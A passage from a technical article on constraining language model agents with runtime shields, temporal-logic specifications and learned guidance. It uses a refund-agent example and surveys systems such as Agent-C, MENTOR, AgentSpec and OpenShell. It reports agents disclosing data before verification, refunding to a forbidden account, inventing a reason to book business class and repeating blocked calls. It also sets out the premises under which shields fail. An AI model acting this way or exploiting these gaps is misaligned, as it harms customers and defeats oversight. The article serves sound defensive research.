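# Runtime shields and learned guidance for language model agents

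## How an agent acts and where it can be constrained

A language model agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, calling tools to do things such as query a database or make a payment, and reading the results before continuing. Companies use agents for customer service, travel booking and purchasing, where a single wrong call can disclose a customer's records or send money to the wrong account. Developers try to prevent such calls through training, which changes how the model tends to behave, and through mechanisms that act while the agent runs.

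The two main runtime mechanisms are shields and learned guidance. A shield checks each action the agent proposes against a formal specification, a machine-checkable statement of which runs are acceptable, and blocks actions that would violate it. Learned guidance shifts the model's probabilities toward outputs that a scoring function trained on data rates as safe, but it doesn't forbid any output outright.

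### The agent loop

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, a sampling program draws one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes fresh probabilities for the longer text. The probability of a whole string is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

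p(τ₁ … τₙ | c) = p(τ₁ | c) × p(τ₂ | c, τ₁) × … × p(τₙ | c, τ₁ … τₙ₋₁)

Here c is the context: the instructions, the conversation and any results so far.

An agent's actions are strings of this kind. A tool call is a structured request with a tool name and arguments, and generating one has no effect on the world. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". A program outside the model reads the request, runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, which the model then uses to generate its next call. OpenAI describes the same flow for its own models. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or a call reserved for finishing.

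Suppose a shop's refund agent has four tools: `verify_customer`, `open_order`, `refund` and `done`. A customer writes that a camera arrived broken. The model generates a call to `verify_customer` with the customer's email address, and the program returns a customer number. The model then generates a call to `open_order` for the camera, and the program returns the order record, which shows that the customer paid $340 by credit card. The model generates a call to `refund` for $340 to that card, the program confirms the refund, and the model generates a call to `done`.

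The sequence of calls and results is the trace of the run. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, write it as h = [o₀, α₁, o₁, …, αₗ, oₗ], where o₀ is the task, each αᵢ is a tool call and oᵢ is its result. In this notation, an agent is a function from traces to probability distributions over the next call. The notation is useful because whether a call is harmless or a breach can depend on the trace before it. For example, `open_order` is routine after the customer has passed verification but leaks private data if called earlier.

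### Two points of intervention

After the model writes a tool call, the developer's code controls whether it runs. A check at this point can use the tool name and all the arguments. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it works with any model. If the call fails the check, the program can withhold it and return an explanation in place of a result, and the model tries again. However, the check comes after the model has chosen the call, and the model may propose the same call again. Anand and colleagues found that agents kept repeating blocked calls when the guard gave no hint of what to do instead.

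Some tool calls run before the developer's application can check them. Anthropic runs web search, code execution and a few other tools on its own servers, and the application usually receives the call and its result together.

The other place to intervene is earlier, when the model chooses its next token. Suppose the refund agent has just started and the model is about to write a tool name. It gives `open_order` a probability of 0.55, `verify_customer` 0.30, `refund` 0.10 and `done` 0.05. (The numbers are invented, and each name counts as one token for simplicity.) If `open_order` is forbidden at this point, masking sets its probability to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one, so `verify_customer` rises to 0.67, `refund` to 0.22 and `done` to 0.11. The model never writes the forbidden call, so it doesn't have to retry.

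Masking tokens is harder when tool names begin the same way. In Anand and colleagues' travel-booking example, `book_flight` and `book_train` can share their first tokens, so a mask can block a token only when every name it could lead to is forbidden. Filtering each argument separately can also let a bad combination through, because a customer's PayPal account may be a valid destination for one refund but not for another. Anand and colleagues therefore also check the finished call after filtering its tokens.

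Token-level methods also need access to the full set of next-token probabilities and the ability to change them, which most developers do not have. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore built two versions of Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. One is for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and intervenes while the model is generating a call. The other resamples larger units of output, for commercial models whose providers do not expose probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

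Access has not improved since. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the request fields for log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) whenever the model's reasoning is switched on. Reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, though it can be in some of the cheaper GPT-6 models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers requests to Claude in OpenAI's format, lists the log-probability field as ignored, along with `logit_bias`, a field for raising or lowering the scores of chosen tokens. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log probabilities for the chosen token and its top alternatives on Google's cloud platform. When a developer, J_Kvt, later asked on Google's forum why newer models returned none (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that the 3.X models no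 longer supply them.

When a provider returns a few top alternatives, the developer can read them but can't steer the model, because steering means changing the distribution before the sampler draws from it. Providers can do this on their own servers, and they sell a limited form of constraint. Anthropic's structured outputs feature, for example, guarantees that a response conforms to a schema the developer supplies. But a schema fixes only the shape of a single call and can't require that another call come first. A developer who uses a closed model must therefore mostly enforce rules about order and history after the model has generated the complete call.

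### Specifications, and the refund agent's rules

A specification sorts traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review of 38 studies, treat writing the specification, checking a plan against it and enforcing the result as separate stages, each with its own ways of failing. The usual language for the first stage is temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Amir Pnueli proposed its best-known form, linear temporal logic, in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Three operators are enough for the refund agent:

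- Always, written G: the condition holds at every step of the run.
- Eventually, written F: the condition holds at some step before the run ends.
- Not before, written ¬a W b: a does not happen until b has happened. If b never happens, a never may.

The shop has three rules and one obligation. Below, x is an order, m is a payment method and r is a customer's request. Each formula applies to every order or request separately.

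| | In words | In temporal logic |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Verify the customer before opening an order | ¬open_order(x) W verified_owner(x) |
| Rule 2 | Refund only to the original payment method | G (refund(x, m) → m = original_method(x)) |
| Rule 3 | Grant a large refund only for a good reason | G (large_refund(x) → good_reason(x)) |
| Obligation | Resolve every request, or hand it to a person, before `done` | F (resolved(r) ∨ handed_over(r)) |

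Rules 1 and 2 are simplified from the retail policies of tau-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Even precise rules like these must be written carefully. The version of rule 1 that Kamath and colleagues wrote for tau-bench requires that the customer look-up succeeded, that the customer it found owns this particular order, and that the order exists. Without the second condition, a fraudster could verify under their own name and open anyone's order. Rule 2 cannot always be checked from the trace alone, because the trace may not contain the original payment method. Kamath and colleagues let their specifications query the shop's database for such facts.

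Both are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Any violation is visible in a finite trace, because the run breaks the property at a specific call and no later call can undo that. For example, an agent that opens an order before verifying the customer has broken rule 1, even if it verifies the customer a moment later. This makes safety properties convenient for a shield, which has to decide on each call without knowing what comes after.

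An obligation is a requirement that something must be done before the run ends. An unresolved request becomes a violation only at `done`, because the agent can still attend to it until then. A shield can therefore refuse `done` as long as a request is open, which amounts to a not-before rule on `done`. This prevents a premature finish but does not ensure that the refund is made, since the agent could keep reopening the same order, without breaking any rule, until it runs out of steps. Anand and colleagues refuse `done` up to a preset limit on the number of calls and add reminders of what is still outstanding.

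Rule 3 is less precise than the others in the table, though it looks just as formal. The shop can define "large" by choosing a figure, say $200, but it has no such definition for "good reason". Someone or something must read the customer's message and decide whether the reason is good before the formula can be evaluated. The component that turns free text into the facts a specification refers to is called a labeler, and it is often a language model itself. The obligation may also need a labeler if a message to the customer is the only sign that the agent has refused a request.

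Commercial rules include both kinds. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) contrast requirements that a program can verify, such as an airline's rule against helping once the customer has flown part of the trip, with bare goals, such as an instruction to refuse "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe". They also mention a rule that refunds above $50 require approval. A shop could replace rule 3 with that rule and gain a condition it can check, but it would be a different rule, and a person would have to do the judging. Letting the agent vouch for the reason is also unsafe, because Anand and colleagues saw agents in their travel-booking tests invent an urgent reason to book business class.

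### Hard or soft, written or learned

Interventions on an agent differ in their force and in the source of their criterion. A hard intervention gives some choices probability zero, while a soft one only makes them more or less likely. The criterion may be a rule that a person wrote down or something a training process extracted from data. Discussions of agent safety tend to mix up these two distinctions by contrasting formal methods that forbid with learned methods that nudge, but both hard and soft interventions can use either kind of criterion.

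| | Criterion written down | Criterion learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Formal shield: blocks any call that breaks the specification | Judge model as a gate: blocks any call that a trained model rates as unsafe |
| Soft | Rule-based boost: raises the probability of calls that the specification marks as progress | Learned guidance: raises the probability of outputs that a trained score rates as safe |

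Hong and colleagues mainly distinguish between the columns, which they call symbolic and neural guardrails. They argue that neural guardrails, mostly language models acting as judges, make bad actions less likely but cannot rule them out. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026), which covers image generators and robot planning, distinguishes between the rows and describes soft guidance as a probabilistic incentive that offers no guarantee. Both criticisms are fair, but they concern different failures. A gate with a learned criterion lets a bad call through when the judge misreads it, while a soft intervention can let one through even when the criterion is right, because the sampler can still draw an unlikely token. In the invented example above, dividing the probability of `open_order` by five instead of masking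 it leaves about 0.20 after rescaling, so one run in five would still begin by breaking rule 1.

Formal shields and learned guidance are in opposite corners of the table. A formal shield requires a specification, from which an algorithm can work out in advance which calls to block. Learned guidance requires examples and a model trained on them, typically to estimate how likely a partial run is to end safely. It is attractive for rule 3 because nobody has to define a good reason for a large refund if there are enough past decisions to learn from.

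Kamath and colleagues give an example of a constraint that is both hard and learned. They ran a tau-bench task in which a customer, Sofia Li, wants to return a digital camera. They guarded the agent with DynaGuard, a language model that checks an agent's behaviour against policies the developer supplies. The agent looked up the order and disclosed its details without first identifying the customer. DynaGuard was meant to catch this error but misjudged it.

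The most common safeguard, putting the rules in the prompt, belongs in the soft, written cell. Kamath and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the refund policy in its instructions, still attempted to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account when the original payment had come from a credit card. The rule was clear, and it matches rule 2 except that tau-bench also allows refunds to an existing gift card. A stronger method in the same cell changes token probabilities directly. Once `verify_customer` has succeeded, the specification identifies `open_order` as the call that moves the request forward, and the system raises the probability of its tokens. MENTOR, by Anand and colleagues, combines this method with hard masking, so a single system can occupy more than one cell.

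The columns also overlap. Hong and colleagues point to systems described as rule-based in which a language model writes the rules or carries out the checks. A shield that enforces rule 3 is also mixed. It uses a written formula and a hard block, but a trained labeler decides whether the customer's reason was good.

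## The case for formal shields: how a shield is computed and what it proves

Suppose the refund agent opens an order before verifying the customer in one run out of a thousand. A shop with 10,000 conversations a day would then disclose private data about ten times a day, and a fraudster could keep starting new conversations until one of them worked. The argument for formal shields is that a rule that allows no exceptions should not depend on a model's probabilities, however small they are. More training does not remove the problem. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Penalizing unsafe actions makes such an agent safer but does not guarantee that it will never choose one, even when it acts on the best of its knowledge.

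A shield enforces its rule outside the model. Its guarantee covers any agent, including a badly trained or manipulated one, because the proof assumes nothing about how the agent picks its actions. Auditors also have less to examine. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) suggests certifying a small shield against the critical requirements instead of the complex system behind it.

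### From halting a program to planning ahead

The idea has roots in control engineering and computer science. Ramadge and Wonham's 1987 supervisory control theory describes how a high-level controller can disable some of a lower-level controller's actions. Computer scientists developed runtime enforcement for programs. As Bloem and colleagues recount, Schneider's method halts a program that violates a property, Ligatti's suppresses or inserts actions, and Falcone's holds actions back until the execution is known to be safe.

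None of these suits a hardware circuit, which cannot pause because it must produce an output at every step. For such circuits, Bloem and colleagues introduced shield synthesis, in which an algorithm builds the enforcing component, called a shield, from a few critical properties. One of their examples is a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must never be green in both directions, both must be red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must be red before green switches from one road to the other. A real controller may also handle car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the time of day, which can make it too complex to verify. The shield enforces only the three properties, and the synthesis tool built it in a fraction of a second.

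In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the method to learning agents. A learning agent tries out actions to see what they do, so its designer can't assume that violations are rare, as a circuit designer can. The shield therefore has to work from the first step of training. Alshiekh and colleagues compute it from the specification and a rough model of the agent's surroundings.

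### Turning a rule into a game

The construction starts by translating the specification into an automaton, a finite set of states with a transition for every possible call and result. The automaton for rule 1, which forbids opening an order before verification, has three states: unverified, verified and violated. A successful verification moves it from unverified to verified, and a call to `open_order` in the unverified state moves it to violated. An algorithm can produce such an automaton for any safety property written in linear temporal logic.

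The automaton records only what has happened, so the construction adds a model of the environment that lists the possible results of each action. The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must include every result that can occur. Combining the two gives a graph in which each state pairs an automaton state with a model state.

A water tank example from Alshiekh and colleagues shows why the model matters. The tank must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but three seconds later the tank may hold 100 litres. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. This limit is computed from a combined graph of 602 states and appears nowhere in the specification.

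The next step is to treat the graph as a game. The agent picks an action, the environment picks one of the possible results, and the agent loses if play reaches an unsafe state. The game treats the environment as an opponent, though real customers and databases are not, because a strategy that beats an opponent works for every sequence of results, including very unlikely ones.

An algorithm then works backwards from the unsafe states to find those from which the agent can no longer be sure of avoiding a violation:

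D₀ = the unsafe states

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ together with every state s in which each action has some possible result that leads into Dᵢ

The graph is finite, so at some point a round adds nothing new and the computation stops. The states that remain outside form the winning region, W. From any state in W, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in W whatever the result. The shield allows exactly these actions:

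Allowed(s) = every action a such that all possible results of a lead from s into W

The running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph, which can be enormous because each additional fact multiplies the number of states. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle billions of states, and that designers can often shrink a model greatly by dropping anything irrelevant to safety.

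### A locked order

Suppose the refund agent has two more tools. `lock_order` stops the warehouse from changing an order while the agent works on it, and `unlock_order` releases it. The agent may unlock an order only after `verify_customer` has succeeded, and no order may still be locked when the run ends. A run ends when the agent calls `done` or has made four other calls. Verification can fail, for instance because the customer mistypes an email address, but the agent may try again. Once verification succeeds, it remains valid.

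With a single order, three facts describe the state of the game: whether the order is locked, whether the customer is verified and how many calls are left. Here `refund` stands for all other calls, each of which uses up one call and changes neither of the first two facts. A run that starts with an unlocked order, an unverified customer and four calls can reach sixteen combinations of these facts without breaking the verification rule. The backward computation sorts them as follows.

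- **Start.** Two combinations are violations: the order is locked and no calls are left, with the customer either verified or not.
- **Round 1.** The order is locked, the customer is unverified and one call is left. Unlocking breaks the verification rule, `done` ends the run with the order locked, and anything else uses up the last call. This combination is lost. With a verified customer it would be safe, because the agent could spend its last call on unlocking.
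- **Round 2.** The order is locked, the customer is unverified and two calls are left. The agent can only hope to verify and then unlock. If verification fails, it lands in the combination from round 1, so this one is lost too.
- **Round 3.** The same reasoning applies with three calls left.
- **Round 4.** Nothing new turns up, and the computation stops.

Five combinations are lost and eleven make up the winning region. In those where the run is still going, the shield has these settings:

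| Order | Customer | Calls left | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | Unverified | 1 to 4 | `verify_customer`, `refund`, `done` | `lock_order`, `unlock_order` |
| Unlocked | Verified | 2 or 3 | All five | None |
| Unlocked | Verified | 1 | All except `lock_order` | `lock_order` |
| Locked | Verified | 2 | All except `done` | `done` |
| Locked | Verified | 1 | `unlock_order` | The other four |

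The agent can verify, lock, refund and unlock, which takes exactly four calls. It cannot lock first.

A program that only checks each call against the rules would let the agent lock first, because locking an order breaks no rule. If verification then fails twice, the agent has one call left and no way to comply. Refusing `done` at that point doesn't help, since the limit ends the run anyway. Even a checker that searched for a compliant continuation would allow the lock, because the agent could still verify successfully, refund and unlock. Under the game's stricter test, the agent must be able to comply whatever results come back.

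Not everything called a shield passes this test. *Safety Shields, an Automated Failure Handling Mechanism for BDI Agents* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2022) attaches monitors to agents that follow hand-written plans. The monitor appends each new event to the trace and stops the event if the longer trace violates the specification, so it would let the lock through. MENTOR (Anand and colleagues), a system for language model agents, does solve a game. It marks a call as unsafe if the call violates a requirement immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable.

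### Lists, corrections and minimal interference

A shield can apply such a table before or after the agent chooses an action. If it acts before, it gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. For a language model, this corresponds to masking the names of forbidden tools. If it acts after, it checks the chosen action and replaces it if it is unsafe. This correcting kind is easier to add because it works with an agent that is already trained and has no information about the shield.

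However, a correcting shield has to find a replacement, and the safety proof holds whichever safe action it picks. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues picks an arbitrary one. If the refund agent tries to lock the order too early, `verify_customer` and `done` are equally safe replacements, but only `verify_customer` helps the customer. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore suggest that the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one. Sometimes only one replacement is safe. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields for rules about numbers, which a shop would need for refund amounts. In their example, a system receives a whole number at each step and must answer with another. After an input below 10, the next answer must be above 9, and when the input is 10 or more, the answer must not exceed it. If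 the inputs are 5 and then 10, the second answer has to be 10, so the shield changes a proposed 11 to 10.

A shield that refused every action except `done` would be safe, because it would never leave an order locked. Shield designers therefore also require minimal interference, which means the shield may block an action only if allowing it could lead to a violation that the agent could not prevent. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their construction meets this requirement. For every blocked action, they describe an environment, consistent with the model and the run so far, in which the action could lead to a violation whatever the agent does afterwards. Bloem and colleagues, whose circuits need immediate corrections, also limit how long the shield may keep overriding the outputs after a single violation.

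The shield's interference is minimal only relative to the model. Most customers probably verify at the first attempt, so locking the order first would nearly always end well, but the shield still blocks it. If the shop could guarantee that a second attempt always succeeds, and added that guarantee to the model, the same algorithm would allow the agent to lock the order with its first call.

### The guarantee and its premises

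If a run starts in W and only actions in Allowed(s) take effect, the run never violates the specification. The proof is by induction. The starting state is in W. Every state in W has at least one allowed action, and every possible result of an allowed action is also in W. So the run stays in W, which contains no unsafe state.

The theorem applies to a real agent only if five premises hold: the model of the environment is correct, the specification is correct, the shield has full information about the current state, every action passes through the shield, and a safe action is always available. These premises are demanding, but an engineer can check each one without knowing anything about the language model that proposes the actions.

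**The model must be correct.** Suppose verification expires after ten minutes, but the model omits this. The shield allows the agent to lock the order after verifying, the agent takes too long, and the order stays locked. Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model, and that it cannot prevent harm caused by something the model leaves out. The construction by Alshiekh and colleagues counts any result outside the model as a win for the agent, so the proof guarantees nothing after that point.

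**A correct specification.** The shield enforces the formula that its designers wrote, even where it differs from the rule they meant.

**Full observation.** The shield must be able to observe the facts on which its decision depends. If the result of `verify_customer` arrives as free text and a labeler misreads a failure as a success, the shield looks up the wrong row of the table and allows the lock. A cautious shield can track every state that fits the evidence and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. This blocks more actions and is much harder to compute. Finding good strategies under partial observation can even be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

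The proof assumes that the shield intercepts every action. But a second agent or an employee may lock the order through another system, or a provider may run a tool on its own servers. The shield then misses both the action and the resulting change of state, so it bases later decisions on a false record.

A safe action always exists inside the winning region W, but a run may start outside it. If an earlier run crashed and left the order locked, the next one starts with a locked order and an unverified customer, which is a state outside W. Some specifications have an empty winning region, and Rodríguez and colleagues note that no shield exists for them. Designers can lower the requirement or define a fallback, such as having a drone land.

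The shop decides which tools exist, so a better option is to add a `hand_over` call that always gets staff to release the order. A locked order with one call left would then be safe even for an unverified customer, so the shield could let the agent lock first as long as another call remained afterwards.

### Accepting a small risk

Treating customers as opponents is very restrictive when verification fails only because of typing errors. Suppose each verification attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. An agent that locks the order with its first call has three calls left, so it can make two attempts and still unlock. It fails only if both attempts fail, which has probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If it locks with its second call, it can make only one attempt, and the risk of failure is 10%. If it locks with its third, failure is certain.

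A probabilistic shield blocks actions whose risk is too high. It needs a Markov decision process, a model that assigns a probability to each possible result of each action. In the version Könighofer and colleagues describe, the shield allows an action if the agent could still keep the probability of a violation within the next h steps at or below a threshold ε. If ε is 5% and the customer is still unverified, the refund agent may lock the order with its first call but not with its second. The limit of h steps is necessary because even a tiny risk, repeated indefinitely, makes a violation certain.

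The form of the threshold makes a difference. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ lowest available risk

where δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0.5 the agent may take up to twice the lowest risk. This works well when every option is somewhat dangerous. For the refund agent the lowest risk is zero, because it can verify first, so any δ above zero forbids the 1% risk as strictly as a classical shield would. A thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), adapts the definition to compare probabilities of staying safe. An action passes if its probability is at least λ times the best available, so with λ = 0.95 locking first is acceptable at 0.99. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning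 MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed limit but adds a fallback. When no action meets the limit, the shield allows those whose safety is within a set margin of the best.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which a player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. Leaving the dots out of the safety model reduced it from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹² in one maze. The shield looked ten steps ahead. During 300 training games, the share of wins rose from 4% to 84% with one ghost and from 4% to 40% with two. With three ghosts it rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four, in the largest maze, it stayed at zero. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the player, so the shield approved moves that were safe at first but later proved fatal.

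Allowing some risk can also improve performance. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone to fly between buildings in gusty wind. The drone learned faster and earned higher rewards with shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk than with a shield that allowed no risk or without a shield.

However, the shield does not guarantee that a whole run stays within the threshold, because it applies the threshold to each decision separately. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, at each of which the agent can take a safe action or one that fails with probability 0.1. The threshold for the whole run is also 0.1. The shield allows the risky action at the first step because the agent could take the safe action at every later step. It allows the risky action at the other three steps for the same reason, so an agent that takes it every time fails with probability 1 −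 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can be both safe and minimally interfering. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a fatal one, and the permitted risk of death is 50%. An agent that would choose the fatal door in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, so a minimally interfering shield must leave it alone. An agent that would choose it in both rooms is certain to die, so a safe shield must stop it in at least one. But the shield observes only one room per run, so it cannot tell the two agents apart. At a limit of zero, the classical shield is both safe and minimally interfering.

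Designers therefore have to choose what a shield assumes about the paths that a run did not take. Heck and colleagues define a pessimistic shield, which assumes the worst. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more than a classical shield. Their optimistic shield assumes the best, so it blocks little but may exceed the limit. They also build shields gradually from logged decisions, adding a decision only if the total risk stays acceptable. These shields are safe and allow considerably more, though they can require very large logs.

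### Why obligations are harder

The rule that no order may stay locked is an obligation, but the limit of four calls turns it into a safety property because every violation now shows in a short trace. The shield enforces the rule only when one call is left, by allowing only `unlock_order`.

If the unlocking has no deadline, delaying it by one more step is always harmless, so a shield that blocks only harmful steps will let the agent delay it forever. To prevent this, the shield has to force the action at some point. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that any such intervention may be premature, because the agent might have acted on its own a little later. Whatever point the designer picks, a later one would interfere less, so no minimally interfering shield exists.

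If the agent reliably tries every allowed action from time to time, the shield only has to keep it out of states where the obligation has become impossible. It could stop a drone from draining its battery before reaching its destination. Language model agents can't be relied on to do this, since some repeat the same blocked call until the run ends. In *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), the shield instead pushes the agent toward meeting the obligation. The method computes a strategy template, which marks the unsafe actions in each state and the actions that bring the obligation closer to being met. The shield removes the unsafe actions and raises the probability of the helpful ones by an amount the operator can adjust during the run. In the paper's simulated factory, a robot collects rewards but also has to keep returning to certain cells, and this setting determines how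 often it returns. MENTOR adapts the technique to tool calls.

Obligations also depend on the environment more than prohibitions do. An agent can refrain from making a forbidden call, but it cannot make a payment service accept a refund. If the environment model allows the service to decline every attempt, the requirement that each refund go through has an empty winning region, so no shield for it exists. The shop's obligation avoids this problem because a handover to a person also satisfies it, provided the agent can always complete one.

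## Shields built around language model agents

Shield synthesis needs a finite model of every result an action can have. A water tank can be modeled this way, but a refund agent's tools accept free text and read databases that other people keep changing. Most developers of shields for language model agents therefore skip synthesis and check each proposed call against written rules. Some also prove that a policy or a piece of code is correct, but others prove nothing about their checks. Researchers did synthesize the whole shield for one simulated robot.

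### Rules that respond to events

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob, the user's son, but the agent might pick a colleague with the same name. The trigger is a call to the transfer tool, the condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the enforcement step is to ask the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or have a language model re-examine the plan. The last option doesn't guarantee that an unsafe plan will be stopped, because the model may let it proceed.

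Developers write the conditions as functions for each domain, such as one that recognizes destructive shell commands. Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three domains, and its checks took milliseconds. It prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents, on prompts covering 25 types of vulnerability. It also eliminated hazardous actions by household robots in ten task categories and kept self-driving cars within the law in every scenario tested.

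Customer service is a harder test because its rules depend on earlier tool calls and on database records. Kamath and colleagues wrote the tau-bench policies in AgentSpec's language and applied them to three open-weight models. The agents followed the policies in 82% of tasks with AgentSpec and 38% without it. AgentSpec did not reliably make them verify the customer first, and it failed to enforce the airline's limits on cancellations. Kamath and colleagues developed a rival system, but their explanation is plausible. AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to facts in the database that the tools use, such as who owns an order.

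### A solver between the model and its tools

Agent-C, the rival system, adds such facts and a logical check of the whole trace. Its most useful rule form is Before(P, φ₁, P′, φ₂), which translates into first-order logic as

for every step t: if the call at t is P and φ₁ holds, then there is an earlier step t′ at which the call is P′ and φ₂ holds

For rule 1, P is `open_order` and P′ is `verify_customer`. φ₁ is simply "true", and φ₂ requires that the verification succeeded for the owner of this order. With an open-weight model, Agent-C handles each call as follows:

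1. **Parse the call.** The model generates a tool name and then one argument at a time. If an argument has the wrong type, Agent-C discards only that argument and has the model generate it again.
2. **Read the tool state.** Once the call is complete, Agent-C runs read-only functions, written by the tools' developers, that look up facts such as the order's owner.
3. **Extend the trace.** Agent-C appends the proposed call and these facts to a copy of the trace.
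4. **Query the solver.** Z3, a program that determines whether logical formulas can all be true together, receives the specification and the extended trace.
5. **Accept or backtrack.** If the formulas are compatible, the tool runs. If not, Agent-C deletes the call back to the tool name and the model tries again, with a penalty on repeating the same violation.

In symbols, with Ψ for the specification and τ for the trace so far, Agent-C accepts a call if

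Ψ ∧ (the trace begins with τ followed by the call)

is satisfiable. The formula leaves the rest of the run open, so a call passes if at least one continuation would comply. Requiring every continuation to comply would be too strict, because an agent can nearly always break some rule later.

Suppose the refund agent begins by generating `open_order` for the camera. Rule 1 requires an earlier verification, but the trace contains no earlier call, and no later action can change that. The solver finds a contradiction and Agent-C discards the call. If the model then generates `verify_customer` and the returned customer number matches the order's owner, `open_order` passes.

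For rule 2, suppose the agent generates a refund to the customer's PayPal account. One of the developers' functions compares that account with the payment method in the order record and returns "false". The specification requires "true", so no continuation can satisfy it. Kamath and colleagues ran this case with a simulated customer instructed to complain and resist being passed to a human. The guarded agent refused the refund and passed the customer to a human.

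With closed models, Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt after each violation, which wastes more tokens than backtracking. Kamath and colleagues tested both methods on retail tasks with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Agent-C discarded an average of 257 tokens per invocation with re-prompting and 18 with backtracking.

If the model produces no compliant call within the retry limit, Agent-C substitutes a call to `emit_error`, which uses up a turn but breaks no rule. This call changes nothing in the shop's systems and only returns a message listing possible reasons for the failure, which the model can read before its next attempt.

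Agent-C is weaker at enforcing obligations. When the model writes a closing message instead of a tool call, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and queries the solver again. If a required call is still missing, the run ends anyway, with an error status. Kamath and colleagues prove by hand that every call Agent-C allows keeps the trace compliant, but their theorem about complete runs excludes those that end with this error. The proofs also assume that no other process changes the tools' data, which would not hold in a shop where employees edit the same orders.

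Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on tau-bench's 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, plus 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden, such as cancelling a stranger's order. Across all 199 tasks, Agent-C raised conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule, from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Three open-weight Qwen3 models averaged about 38% unguarded, 74% with the judge model DynaGuard and 100% with Agent-C. Unguarded, Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of ordinary retail tasks but in only 24% of adversarial ones. Both closed models date from 2025, so current models may do better unguarded.

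The soundness proof predicts 100% conformance, so that result mainly confirms that the implementation works. The harm score is a more independent test, because Kamath and colleagues listed by hand the calls that would give each adversarial customer what they wanted. With no shield, Sonnet 4.5 made those calls in 29% of the adversarial retail tasks. With Agent-C, no model made them in any task.

### Proofs about permissions

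A solver can also examine a policy before any agent runs under it. NVIDIA offers OpenShell, a runtime that confines agents and enforces their permissions from outside. Long-running agents often need new permissions partway through a task, and people struggle to review so many changes. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, therefore uses a solver to compare policies. *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike*, a design note for OpenShell's policy prover, gives the central query:

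is there an action x such that the candidate policy allows x and the maximum policy does not?

Here x ranges over combinations of program, host, port, network layer, request method and path, and a security team has approved the maximum policy. If the solver finds such an x, the candidate exceeds the maximum policy. If it proves that none exists, the candidate stays within the maximum policy for every possible action, including those no reviewer thought of.

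Suppose the shop's security team lets the refund agent read from the order database but not write to it. The agent then requests access to a new reporting page on the same server, and the draft policy allows every request method there by mistake. The solver would return a write request to that page as a counterexample, and OpenShell could reject the draft before it took effect.

OpenShell is adopting Cedar, an existing access-policy language. One reason, according to Raman (2026) in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*, is that comparing Cedar policies is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always settle the question. AWS says that any property its own Cedar analysis tool confirms holds in all possible scenarios, and that any violation the tool reports corresponds to a real scenario. Raman also mentions a path to policies about time.

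Such proofs show what a policy permits, not whether the program enforcing the policy follows it. They also cover each action in isolation, so they cannot establish rule 1.

### Proofs about the enforcement code

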